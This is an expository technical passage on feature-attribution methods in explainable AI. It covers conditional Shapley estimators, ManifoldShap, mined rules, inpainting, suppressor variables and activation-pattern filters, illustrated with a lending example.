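Regression estimators need no altered inputs at all. They use the fact that the conditional expectation is the prediction with the smallest mean squared error:

$$v(S)=\arg\min_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-a)^2\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

The procedure has four steps.

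1. Run the original model on the training examples and record its outputs.
2. For one subset $S$ of the features, train a second model to predict those outputs from the features in $S$ alone.
3. Give the second model the applicant's values for those features. Its prediction is the estimate of $v(S)$.
4. Repeat this for the other subsets and put the estimates into the Shapley formula.

In the lending example, the second model for $\{E\}$ learns that the output averages 1/2 among employed applicants. The lender's model runs only on real applicants, so $c$ cannot affect the scores, no matter how inaccurate the second model is.

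Training a separate model for every subset is slow, since 14 features have 16,384 subsets. One alternative is a single surrogate model for all of them. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, describe a version that Christopher Frye, one of the inventors of asymmetric Shapley values, proposed with other colleagues in 2021. Such methods are "on-manifold" because they depend only on the model's behaviour where the data lie. Training repeatedly takes an example, picks a random subset $S$, masks the features outside it, and adjusts the surrogate $g_\theta$ to reproduce the original model's output:

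$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{X}\,\mathbb{E}_{S}\bigl[(f(X)-g_\theta(X_S))^2\bigr].$$

The random subsets follow the weights in the Shapley formula. One network can then supply every $v(S)$, but it has to predict well from any combination of features. Taufiq and colleagues consider this network harder to train than the model it helps to explain.

### How accurate the estimators are

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) tested six classes of estimator in increasingly complex simulations. Parametric methods were generally the most accurate when their assumed distribution was correct or nearly correct. Regression methods were often slow to train but could then explain new cases almost instantly, while Monte Carlo methods were often quicker to train but took much longer to explain new cases.

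Olsen and Christensen extended this comparison in 2026 with TabPFN, a foundation model for tables. Its developers pre-trained it on more than 100 million synthetic datasets. It takes a table of examples as part of its input and predicts outcomes for new rows without further training, so an analyst can apply it to many subsets of features without training thousands of models.

Olsen and Christensen simulated eight normally distributed features at four levels of correlation, from 0 to 0.9. They trained a model on 1,000 observations of a function with curved effects and interactions, then compared estimated and true Shapley values for another 250. Parametric methods did best, helped by assuming the right kind of distribution. They became notably less accurate when the researchers replaced the normal distribution with the Burr distribution. TabPFN was the best regression method and outperformed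 the generative methods at correlations of 0.5 and 0.9.

Nobody knows the true scores for real datasets. The comparison there uses a measure from Frye's 2021 work, the squared gap between the model's prediction and the estimated value function, averaged over subsets and test cases:

$$\mathrm{MSE}_v=\operatorname{mean}_{S,\,i}\bigl(f(x^{(i)})-\hat v(S,x^{(i)})\bigr)^2.$$

In expectation, this gap consists of the estimator's own error and the variation in predictions that remains when only the features in $S$ are known. The remaining variation is the same for all estimators, so a smaller gap means a better estimator, but even a perfect estimator would not reach 0. The measure can therefore rank estimators, but it does not show how far any explanation is from the truth.

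| Dataset and number of features | Type of model explained | Independence assumed | Best method without TabPFN | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, continuous (7) | smooth | 8.679 | 1.169 | 1.135 |
| Abalone, all (8) | smooth | 9.144 | 1.180 | 1.142 |
| Diabetes (10) | smooth | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Wine (11) | random forest | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| Adult (14) | boosted trees | 0.041 | 0.026 | 0.029 |

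The TabPFN column gives the best result from applying TabPFN separately to each subset. For the abalone data, where the continuous features have an average correlation of 0.89, most of the improvement comes from dropping the independence assumption, and the choice among the better estimators matters far less.

TabPFN did worse on the last two datasets, where the models were built from decision trees, so their outputs change in jumps. Olsen and Christensen call the difference slight, which is fair for Adult, but on Wine TabPFN's result was much closer to that of assuming independence than to that of the best tree-based estimator. They repeat the 2023 comparison's advice to choose an estimator that resembles the model being explained, so no estimator is a safe default.

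TabPFN's clearest advantage is speed. With it, explaining the full abalone test set took about 4 minutes, compared with roughly 12 hours for a variational autoencoder, and explaining the 162 test cases from Adult took three days rather than 35. The comparison is inexact because TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the other methods ran on ordinary processors.

It worked less well as a single surrogate for all subsets. Marking the unknown features as missing gave poor results, probably because entirely missing columns were rare in the synthetic training data. Including masked examples in the input table helped, but the table could hold only 50,000 rows, or about three per subset with 14 features. The researchers tested no more than 14 features because they wanted to calculate every subset exactly, so the results do not show how accurate the estimates would be for a model with hundreds of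 inputs.

### Cutting the inputs to a permitted region

Taufiq and colleagues agree with Janzing and colleagues that a causal attribution should use the interventional distribution, but they want to keep impossible inputs out of it. Their method, ManifoldShap, draws the unknown features as the interventional value function does, discards every completed input outside a region $\mathcal{Z}$, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1:

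$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\,X\in\mathcal{Z}\bigr]=\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\,\mathbb{1}(X\in\mathcal{Z})\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]}{\mathbb{P}\bigl(X\in\mathcal{Z}\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr)}.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}(X\in\mathcal{Z})$ is 1 for inputs inside the region $\mathcal{Z}$ and 0 otherwise. Janzing and colleagues read $do(X_S=x_S)$ as drawing the unknown features without regard to the known ones.

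Let $\mathcal{Z}$ contain the three possible combinations of employment and salary. The two filters then give the approved applicant the following values.

| Known features | Conditional $v(S)$ | ManifoldShap $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| employment | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| salary | 1 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only when employment alone is known. ManifoldShap then draws her salary from all applicants, a third of whom have high salaries. The region excludes neither salary because an employed applicant can have either. The conditional function draws her salary from employed applicants only, half of whom have high salaries.

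The ManifoldShap scores are therefore 0 for employment and 2/3 for salary, the same as under the logical rule, instead of 1/12 and 7/12. Like the rule, the region does not reweight the combinations it permits. Taufiq and colleagues regard this as an advantage because it keeps the calculation close to the interventional one. They prove that no distribution confined to $\mathcal{Z}$ is closer to the interventional distribution in total variation distance than the one ManifoldShap uses. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event.

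In practice the analyst has to estimate the region. One way is to fit a density to the data and keep inputs whose density exceeds a threshold. The analyst sets the threshold so that a chosen share of held-out examples falls inside the region. Kernel density estimation places a small bump on every data point and adds the bumps up, but it needs far more data as the number of features grows. The error rate that Taufiq and colleagues give implies that halving the mean squared error takes about 2.4 times as much data with one feature and 64 times as much with 20. They suggest variational autoencoders for larger problems.

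Another method alters randomly chosen features of real examples and trains a classifier to distinguish the altered examples from the originals. The classifier's output replaces $\mathbb{1}(X\in\mathcal{Z})$ in the formula. The classifier's training labels are imperfect because some altered examples are still realistic.

The main theoretical result is a robustness guarantee. If two models differ by at most $\delta$ everywhere in $\mathcal{Z}$, their value functions differ by at most $\delta$ for every subset of features. This is because $v(S)$ is an average of outputs inside the region, where the two models' outputs differ by at most $\delta$. Two versions of the lender's model with $c=0$ and $c=1$ agree throughout $\mathcal{Z}$, so they get identical scores.

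Taufiq and colleagues also prove that the interventional and conditional functions lack this guarantee for any region that leaves out some of the data. For the conditional function, this is less serious than it sounds, because the proof changes the model enormously on real cases outside the region, which must change an average over real cases. The conditional function has the same guarantee if the region covers every case that occurs.

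Random Joint Baseline Shapley, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2022, multiplies each output by the density of the altered input instead of using the density to filter inputs. Taufiq and colleagues show how this can fail with two independent, normally distributed features and the model $f(x)=\exp(x_1^2/2)$. The density contains the factor $\exp(-x_1^2/2)$, which cancels the model's output, so the first feature always scores 0 even though it is the only one the model uses.

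Their first experiment used two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a function that returns the first. They compared this function with an altered version that also responds strongly to the second feature, but only outside a region containing an estimated 99.9 percent of the data. Both functions had a test error of 0. For the original function, the conditional scores ranked the irrelevant second feature first in more than 30 percent of 500 cases, ManifoldShap did so in 4 percent, and the interventional scores never did. For the altered version, the interventional scores ranked the second feature first in more than half of the cases, and ManifoldShap did so in about 10 percent.

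The rise from 4 to 10 percent is odd, because the robustness result predicts no change if the region is exact. An imperfect estimate of the boundary may have caused it. The experiment also treats the original function's interventional scores as the truth, which was bound to make the conditional scores look inaccurate.

The second experiment tested a deception that Slack and colleagues devised in 2020. The classifier used only a sensitive feature, race, for realistic inputs and two invented features for unrealistic ones. Taufiq and colleagues built such classifiers for COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 defendants in Florida, and for a dataset of crime in US communities, where the sensitive feature was the white share of the population. They made the invented features correlate with the sensitive one.

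Both the interventional and the conditional scores ranked an invented feature first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first in most cases and never ranked an invented feature first. But the test favoured ManifoldShap, because the classifiers switched behaviour at the boundary of the same region the filter used. A real attacker could choose a different boundary, and Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the model inside $\mathcal{Z}$ can alter the scores considerably.

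A larger region brings ManifoldShap closer to the interventional scores but admits more inputs that are unlike the data. ManifoldShap guarantees a score of 0 for an unused feature only if the region sets a separate range for each feature, without excluding combinations of values. The region in the lending example excludes one such combination, and an applicant with neither a job nor a high salary gets a score of $-1/6$ for employment even if $c=1$.

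### Rules mined from a dataset

A region defined by a neural network is hard for an expert to check. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* instead presents an algorithm that learns rules people can read.

1. It removes the column that the classifier is meant to predict, so that only the features remain.
2. It picks one value of one feature and treats it as the class to predict.
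3. A solver looks for short if-then rules that predict this value from the other features and have no exceptions in the data.
4. The algorithm blocks each rule it finds, along with other wordings of the same rule.
5. It repeats the search for other values and features until it runs out of rules or reaches a limit that the user has set.

In the lending data, the algorithm would find that a high salary implies a job. The rule that having no job implies a low salary is logically equivalent, so step 4 would block it. The remaining rule then restricts the inputs in an abductive explanation as an expert's rule would.

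The study used 24 public datasets. Dividing their numerical features into four, five or six intervals produced 62 versions in total. The researchers explained decision lists (ordered sets of if-then rules), boosted trees and neural networks with binary weights. The table gives the average size of the smallest abductive explanation without and with the mined rules, for four datasets with six intervals.

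| Dataset | Decision list | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 7.46 → 3.65 | 5.02 → 2.84 | 7.51 → 3.00 |
| COMPAS | 5.65 → 3.74 | 3.91 → 3.09 | 4.40 → 2.79 |
| Lending | 5.30 → 4.30 | 1.99 → 1.80 | 4.36 → 2.49 |
| Recidivism | 9.51 → 5.58 | 6.04 → 4.04 | 7.01 → 4.01 |

Some individual explanations shrank much more, in one case from 17 features to 2. The rules made contrastive explanations larger, however. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction if they take other values while the rest stay fixed. Rules forbid some of those changes, so other features may have to change too. For the decision list on Adult, the smallest contrastive explanation grew from an average of 1.00 features to 1.60.

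A mined rule can also remove a contrastive explanation. If $c=0$ in the lending example, either taking away the approved applicant's job or lowering her salary is enough to change the decision. Under the mined rule, only the change in salary remains as an explanation. The researchers recognise this possibility but report no such case in their experiments.

Mining finished within 30 seconds for 59 of the 62 datasets and within 3,000 seconds for the other three. An exhaustive search found about 2,100 rules per dataset on average, and the average rule was correct for just over 99 percent of held-out cases. With so many rules, even small error rates can add up. If the average rule fails for 0.9 percent of new cases, a new case will break about 19 of 2,100 rules on average. The failures may cluster in a few unusual cases, but the filter would still treat those real cases as impossible.

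The algorithm can also identify which rules an explanation relied on. It first checks whether the explanation holds without any rules. If it does not, the algorithm removes the rules one at a time and restores a rule whenever the explanation fails without it. The remaining rules are all necessary for that explanation, although testing the rules in a different order could leave a different set.

This report gives information that the explanation alone does not. In the lending example, the filtered explanation for the approval is a high salary, whatever $c$ is. If $c=1$, the explanation holds without any rules, so the report is empty. If $c=0$, the report lists the rule that high earners have jobs, so a reader can see that the model might reject a high earner without a job.

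The researchers also used the rules to check explanations from SHAP and LIME. They tested whether the features whose scores supported the prediction were enough to guarantee it. For the neural networks, SHAP's explanations passed 59 percent of the time without the rules and 95 percent with them, while LIME's rose from 8 to 48 percent. The explanations were the same both times, because neither method had used the rules. The rules removed counterexamples from the test, so the higher figures are more accurate only if those counterexamples are impossible.

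### Replacements from a generative model

Images are harder to describe with rules, but a generative model can learn what usually belongs in a missing part of a picture. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, used an inpainter, a neural network that fills gaps in photographs. If $m$ is a mask with the value 1 for each pixel to replace, and $G(m,x)$ is the inpainter's output for image $x$, the altered image is

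$$\bar x=x\odot(1-m)+G(m,x)\odot m,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. The attribution method then compares the classifier's outputs for $x$ and $\bar x$ as usual.

Cruder replacements can distort attributions, as one photograph of a freight car shows. The classifier gave the correct class a probability of 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey patch lowered this to 0.391, but greying out parts of the background and leaving the car visible lowered it to 0.003. An attribution based on these outputs could rank the background above the car, mainly because the greyed-out image looked strange.

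Agarwal and Nguyen added the inpainter to three existing methods. The sliding-patch method moves a grey square across the image and records how far the probability falls at each position. LIME divides the image into segments and greys out random sets of them. Meaningful Perturbation searches for a small area that lowers the probability most when blurred. Agarwal and Nguyen first simplified this method to make it more stable. They tested all three methods on correctly classified images, 2,000 from ImageNet and 2,000 from Places365, a collection of scenes.

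Localisation error measures how often a box derived from the attribution fails to overlap sufficiently with a box around the object. The deletion score measures how quickly the predicted probability falls as the highest-ranked pixels are removed, and a lower score means a faster fall. The table gives the ImageNet results with and without inpainting.

| Method | Localisation error (%) | Deletion score |
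|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | 41.90 → 38.95 | 0.200 → 0.177 |
| LIME | 28.05 → 26.55 | 0.136 → 0.117 |
| Simplified Meaningful Perturbation | 24.40 → 24.03 | 0.153 → 0.131 |

Localisation improved only slightly. Even with inpainting, the sliding patch did no better than a box around the entire image, which has an error of about 39 percent. For Meaningful Perturbation, nearly all of the gain came from the simplification, since the original version had an error of 29.35 percent.

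Neither measure directly tests whether an attribution is faithful to the classifier. If a classifier recognises freight cars by the rails beneath them, an attribution that highlights the rails is correct but fails the localisation test. The deletion score blanks out pixels, so it relies on the kind of unrealistic image that inpainting is meant to avoid.

The results on consistency are more persuasive. LIME's scores vary with the random segments it greys out, and inpainting reduced this variation. The classifier assigned about a fifth of LIME's greyed-out images to three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and a type of mushroom. Its predictions for the inpainted images were spread almost evenly over the classes. LIME's original scores therefore depended partly on how the classifier responds to grey, puzzle-like patterns. However, ordinary LIME was more consistent for many photographs of birds and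 medium-sized objects.

Inpainting also removed information effectively. Agarwal and Nguyen replaced the bird in 1,000 photographs and used another classifier to identify the species. It was right for 26.4 percent of the images when the bird was blurred, 13.3 percent when it was greyed out and 8.9 percent when it was inpainted. Random noise lowered accuracy to 4.4 percent but left an obviously artificial shape. Inpainting thus partly avoided the trade-off in *Back to the Baseline*, where gentler replacements kept more of the original information.

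However, the explanation now depends on what the inpainter has learned. When the mask covers part of the freight car, the inpainter may complete the car from what is still visible. The classifier's output then barely changes, and the covered part gets little credit even if the classifier relies on it. Similarly, the conditional value function in the lending example fills in a job for anyone with a high salary, which restores the information the method was meant to remove.

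The inpainter can also introduce false evidence. When Agarwal and Nguyen kept a bird and had the inpainter replace everything around it, the inpainter added feathers and beaks to the background. An earlier method, FIDO-CA, gives the inpainter this task, which it was not trained for. Agarwal and Nguyen avoided this task by having Meaningful Perturbation search for an area to remove instead of an area to keep. This does not remove biases that the inpainter and the classifier share, and each pair here was trained on the same image collection. If boats in the collection nearly always appear on water, the inpainter will tend to replace hidden water with more water, and the attribution may never show that the classifier depends on the water.

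Using one generated image per mask also differs from the conditional value function, which averages over all plausible replacements. Suppose 51 percent of employed applicants had low salaries. A generator that always chose the most likely value would give every employed applicant a low salary, so $v(\{E\})$ would be 0 instead of 0.49. Averaging over several generated images would reduce this problem but would take much longer. The inpainter takes about 0.2 seconds per image on a graphics processor, and LIME uses 1,000 altered images by default, so generating ten versions of each would take more than half an hour for a single photograph.

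## Filters that use activation patterns

Most of the filters described so far test whether an input is realistic. A filter can also test how the model responds to its inputs, using an activation pattern, a term with two meanings. In a linear model, an activation pattern describes how each feature varies with the model's output, and a filter can use it to drop features from an explanation. In a neural network, it is the set of neurons that an input switches on, and a filter could use it to reject altered inputs.

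### Weights and patterns in a linear model

A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Brain-imaging researchers train such models to recognise mental states from many recording channels. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) show in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that the channels with the largest weights may not pick up the relevant brain activity, contrary to a common assumption in the field. They warn that a surgeon who relied on the weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

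Their simplest example has two channels. The first picks up a brain signal $s$ mixed with noise $d$, such as a heartbeat, and the second picks up only the noise:

$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d.$$

The best model subtracts the second channel from the first, so its weights are (1, −1) and its output is exactly $s$. The second channel gets as much weight as the first, although it contains none of the signal. Statisticians call this a suppressor variable, a feature that is unrelated to the target by itself but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature.

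A weight describes how the output changes when a feature changes. The activation pattern $\mathbf{a}$ works in the opposite direction and describes how each feature varies with the output. To derive it, write $\hat s$ for the output, measure every variable from its mean, and split the features into a part proportional to the output and a remainder $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ that is uncorrelated with it:

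$$\mathbf{x}=\mathbf{a}\,\hat s+\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}.$$

Taking the covariance of both sides with $\hat s$ eliminates the remainder, so

$$\mathbf{a}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{x},\hat s)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)}=\frac{\Sigma_{\mathbf{x}}\mathbf{w}}{\mathbf{w}^{\top}\Sigma_{\mathbf{x}}\mathbf{w}},$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ contains the weights and $\Sigma_{\mathbf{x}}$ is the covariance matrix of the features. In the example, the output is $s$. If signal and noise are independent, the first channel's covariance with the output is $\mathrm{Var}(s)$ and the second's is 0, so the pattern is (1, 0). If they have equal variances and a correlation of 0.3, the pattern is (1.3, 0.3), because the second channel then does carry some information about the signal.

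A suppressor can even have the largest weight. In a second example from Haufe and colleagues, only the first of two channels has an average that differs between two mental states. The second channel alone has a correlation of 0.04 with the mental state, but the best classifier gives it twice the weight of the first. Using both channels instead of the first alone raises the correlation from 0.83 to 0.92. The pattern is again zero for the second channel.

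Haufe and colleagues then simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels each. A weak signal appeared in two corners of an 8-by-8 grid, and a much stronger noise source overlapped it in one of them. The patterns had a correlation of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true distribution of the signal over the channels, compared with 0.44 to 0.76 for the weights. The weights also varied much more between datasets.

Each channel's covariance with the true label, calculated without any model, did as well as the patterns. For a model fitted by ordinary least squares, the two are proportional, since the fitted weights satisfy $\Sigma_{\mathbf{x}}\mathbf{w}=\mathrm{Cov}(\mathbf{x},y)$, where $y$ is the target. The pattern then gives no information about the model beyond what the data already show. This suits a neuroscientist who wants to learn about the brain, but is a drawback for someone who wants to know how a particular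 program works.

The lending example shows the same limitation. A pattern depends only on the model's outputs for real cases, so the impossible applicant's output $c$ has no effect on it. For the three real groups of applicants, the output always equals the salary feature, so the pattern is 1 for salary and 1/2 for employment. But if $c=1$, the model is linear with a weight of 0 for employment. A pattern can therefore assign importance to a feature the model doesn't use, as well as none to one it depends on.

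### Three explanations for one patient

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. A physiological marker indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs by sex. A model that subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the marker makes better diagnoses than one that uses the marker alone. A doctor who sees that sex influenced the prediction might wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease or, knowing that it doesn't, that the model is untrustworthy.

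To compare possible explanations, suppose a model outputs $x_1-x_2$, where $x_1$ is a patient's marker reading and $x_2$ is her baseline. Both features average 0. The reading is the baseline plus an independent disease signal, and the baseline and signal are normally distributed with equal variance. One patient has a reading of 0 and a baseline of −1, so the output is 1. Her reading is average across patients but high for someone with such a low baseline.

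| Method | Score for the reading | Score for the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional Shapley values | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| PatternAttribution | 1 | 0 |

The interventional scores give all the credit to the suppressor, because an average reading adds nothing to the output and a low baseline raises it by 1. Conditional scores use realistic replacements but still give the suppressor half the credit, because the expected output is 0 when only the reading or only the baseline is known and 1 when both are known. This problem differs from the one caused by the impossible applicant. Every combination of reading and baseline can occur, so a rule about impossible inputs would not help.

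PatternAttribution comes from Kindermans and colleagues (2018), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*. It measures the output against a reference input, which it estimates from the data. For a linear model, the reference is the original input minus the part that varies with the output:

$$\mathbf{x}_0=\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{a}\,\hat s=(0,-1)-(1,0)=(-1,-1).$$

This describes a patient with the same baseline and no sign of disease. Only the reading differs between the two patients, so it gets the whole score. In general, the score of feature $j$ is $w_j a_j\hat s$, which is 0 if the feature has zero weight in the model or does not covary with the output. The scores add up to $\hat s$ because $\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{a}=1$.

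Deleting the baseline's interventional score would instead leave the reading with a score of 0 and the whole output unexplained. PatternAttribution avoids this by using a comparison in which the baseline stays the same. But its scores do not show that the model uses the baseline, and whether this omission is justified depends on the purpose of the explanation.

### Testing attribution methods on suppressors

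Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically dependent on the target. They suggest, but do not test, estimating which features meet this condition and keeping only those that an ordinary attribution method also highlights. This data-derived filter on the finished attribution would remove employment from the explanation of the lending model with $c=1$, because the model ignores employment. It would also remove the patient's baseline, even though the model in that example uses it.

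Wilming and colleagues tested how well existing methods meet the condition. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths, with 64 pixels per image. The signal appeared in the upper and lower left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. They trained linear classifiers on the images and measured how well each attribution method separated signal pixels from the rest. Their main measure is the chance that a randomly chosen signal pixel scores higher than a randomly chosen other pixel, so guessing gives 0.5.

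At the strongest signal level, where the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, LIME and two versions of permutation importance had a median score of only about 0.6. SHAP did only moderately well, even with its option to account for correlations between features. The linear pattern, PatternAttribution and the related method PatternNet came close to a perfect score. Permutation importance sometimes assigned more importance to the corner with only the distractor than to the corner with only the signal. In a harder version of the test, where every signal pixel also contained the distractor, the methods that had trouble with suppressors did even worse.

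These results depend on the definition of a correct explanation. The benchmark counts a pixel as relevant if it depends on the class, and in these data the pattern estimates exactly that dependence. An attribution that accurately reports the model's use of a suppressor counts as wrong. The benchmark shows that many popular methods do not reveal which features are related to the target, but not that they misdescribe the model.

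Wilming and colleagues also noticed a weakness in the best methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution. The maps these methods produced for a single image closely matched their average maps and barely resembled the image. The researchers suspect that the statistics of the training data dominate these explanations, which would be a serious problem for someone who wants to know why the model made a particular prediction.

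Later studies extended the finding beyond this simulation. In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for the output of popular methods in a two-feature problem. They found that most of the methods they studied give a suppressor a non-zero score when the noise in the two features is correlated. *EXACT* (2024) describes similar failures on images of simple shapes. Smoothing the background noise in these images made pixels outside a shape correlate with those inside it, which turned some of the outside pixels into suppressors. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) calls methods with this behaviour "suppressor attributors".

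How much suppressors matter in practice is less clear, and the 2021 study cautions that its figures may not apply to other kinds of data. A small change to the first example shows why the size of the effect can vary. Suppose that the second channel measures the noise imperfectly and adds noise of its own with variance $v$, while the signal and the shared noise each have a variance of 1. The best linear weights then satisfy

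$$\frac{w_2}{w_1}=-\frac{1}{1+v}.$$

The suppressor's weight is as large as the first channel's when $v=0$, but only a tenth as large when $v=9$. A feature is a strong suppressor only if it fairly cleanly measures noise that affects another feature.

### Patterns in non-linear models

Covariance works as a test in the linear examples because each feature is linearly related to the output. It fails for the earlier model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is true. Neither feature covaries with the output there, so a pattern-based filter would delete both and leave no explanation. A more general test of statistical dependence would not help, because each feature on its own is independent of the output. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition does not cover cases where the information lies in the relationship between features.

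Kindermans and colleagues extended patterns to deep networks by estimating one for each neuron from the data, which is possible because a neuron adds up weighted inputs much as a linear model does. PatternNet traces the output back to the input through these patterns, where a gradient method would use the weights. PatternAttribution instead traces back the score, dividing it among the inputs of each neuron in turn and keeping the total constant from layer to layer.

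The argument for these methods is based on linear models. *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* shows that three earlier methods for deep networks do not give the theoretically correct explanation even for a linear model, the simplest kind of network. It argues that a method should work on linear models before anyone relies on it for a network with millions of parameters. This is a reasonable minimum requirement, but a method that meets it may still fail on deep networks. According to Wilming and colleagues, nobody had validated the two methods on non-linear data with known answers. Harbecke, Schwarzenberg and Alt (2018), in *Learning Explanations from Language Data*, applied PatternAttribution to text and found its explanations meaningful but saw room for improvement.

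*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) takes a different approach with a method called PatternLocal, which concentrates on the model's behaviour near one input. Its test case combines two independent signals with shared noise:

$$x_1=s_1+d,\qquad x_2=s_2-d,\qquad x_3=d.$$

The target is whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ have the same sign, so neither signal is informative alone. The best classifier uses the sign of $(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$, which equals $s_1s_2$. Near an input with signals $s_1^*$ and $s_2^*$, a linear approximation of this product has the weights

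$$\mathbf{w}=(s_2^*,\ s_1^*,\ s_1^*-s_2^*).$$

The suppressor $x_3$ therefore has a non-zero weight whenever the two signals differ, and a local method such as LIME will assign it importance. Applying Haufe's formula to the local weights corrects this, because the noise cancels out of the linear approximation, leaving $s_2^*s_1+s_1^*s_2$, which does not covary with $x_3$. If the signals have equal variance, the pattern is proportional to $(s_2^*,s_1^*,0)$. PatternLocal also gives the suppressor a score of 0. In this example, a local pattern removes the suppressor and keeps both features that a pattern for the whole dataset would delete.

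### Recording which neurons are on

An activation pattern usually means a list of which neurons in a neural network are on and which are off for a given input. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A neuron is on when its output is above 0. Data describing an impossible applicant may turn on some neurons that are off for real applicants.

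A small network for the lending example shows how this can happen. It has two ReLU neurons and the output

$$f(E,S)=\mathrm{ReLU}(E+S-1)+c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(S-E).$$

| Applicant | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| no job, low salary | off | off | 0 |
| job, low salary | off | off | 0 |
| job, high salary | on | off | 1 |
| no job, high salary (impossible) | off | on | $c$ |

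The second neuron is off for every real applicant. Training adjusts a weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error, and changing $c$ has no effect on the error while that neuron is off, so $c$ keeps its random starting value unless the training procedure also penalises large weights. The activation pattern can therefore be used to identify an altered input whose output the training data did not determine.

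To use this observation as a filter, an analyst needs a record of typical patterns. In the simplest method, the analyst runs all the training examples of one class through the network and marks each neuron as always on, always off or mixed. A new input matches the class if every neuron marked on or off is in the same state for that input. Requiring an exact match to a complete pattern would be far too strict for a large network. Even 100 neurons have about $10^{30}$ possible on/off combinations, so an ordinary new input may produce one that no training example did. Marking variable neurons as mixed, or allowing some mismatches, makes the test more lenient.

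### Patterns as verified specifications

*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses activation patterns for formal verification, which means proving that a network behaves correctly on a whole set of inputs. Verification usually covers a small neighbourhood around a known example. The paper instead aims to prove that every input with a certain activation pattern belongs to one class, an approach that builds on 2023 work by Geng and others. Inputs of the same class often activate similar neurons even when they are far apart, so one pattern can cover a larger and less regular region than a set of neighbourhoods.

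They illustrate this with ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. One of its five possible instructions is "weak left". For one type of head-on encounter, there is a region where "weak left" is the right instruction, and the table shows how much of that region each kind of specification covers.

| Specification | Share of the region covered (%) |
|---|---|
| Neighbourhoods of three examples | 4.23 |
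| Patterns learned separately from the three examples and their neighbourhoods | 7.64 |
| One pattern shared by the three examples | 10.61 |
| One pattern shared by the whole region | 26.36 |
| The same kind of pattern with unnecessary neurons removed | 32.43 |

In the last step, an algorithm changes one neuron at a time from "on" or "off" to "either". After each change, a verification program checks whether the pattern still guarantees the class. If it does not, the algorithm restores the neuron's state. Each check takes a lot of computation, so Geng and colleagues also developed faster versions. One uses adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make the network misclassify them, to estimate which neurons matter. They applied this version to VGG-19, an image classifier, but the network was too large for them to verify the resulting patterns.

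These coverage figures do not measure how well a pattern recognises realistic inputs. Even the best specification leaves out about two thirds of the region, so a filter that used it would reject many legitimate inputs. A filter could accept a looser match, since it does not need the strictness that lets a specification guarantee a class. The proof shows only that the network would put all the covered inputs in the same class, not that those inputs can occur.

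If an analyst keeps only the altered inputs that match the verified pattern for the original prediction, that guarantee means none of them can change the prediction. No feature could then be a cause, and the empty set would be a sufficient abductive explanation. A useful filter must therefore also accept inputs that match the typical patterns of other classes.

### Screening altered inputs

Combining these ideas would give the following procedure.

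1. Record the typical activation pattern for each class.
2. Run the model on each altered input and note its prediction and which neurons are on.
3. Discard the altered input if its neurons differ too much from the typical pattern for the class that the model predicts.
4. Calculate the attribution from the remaining inputs.

The same test could serve as the predicate $\mathcal{I}(\mathbf{x})$ in an abductive explanation. The guarantee would then have to hold only for inputs with familiar activation patterns. Geng and colleagues tested patterns as specifications, but steps 3 and 4 remain a proposal.

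The lending example shows a difficulty with the proposal when we compare three small networks that agree on all real applicants. The scores are interventional Shapley values for the approved applicant after filtering.

| Network | Is the impossible applicant's pattern familiar? | Employment | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(E+S-1)+c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(S-E)$ | no, so the filter rejects her | 0 | 2/3 |
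| $\mathrm{ReLU}(S)$ | yes, it matches approved applicants | 0 | 2/3 |
| $\mathrm{ReLU}(E+S-1)$ | yes, it matches rejected applicants | 1/6 | 1/2 |

The filter removes the impossible applicant only if her input activates unfamiliar neurons. It keeps her for the third network, so the scores correctly show that this network requires both a job and a high salary. A logical rule would have hidden the job requirement. But if $c=0$, the first and third networks give the same output for all four combinations and still get different explanations, because of a neuron that has no effect on the output. Removing unnecessary neurons from the recorded pattern, as Geng and colleagues do, would eliminate this inconsistency.

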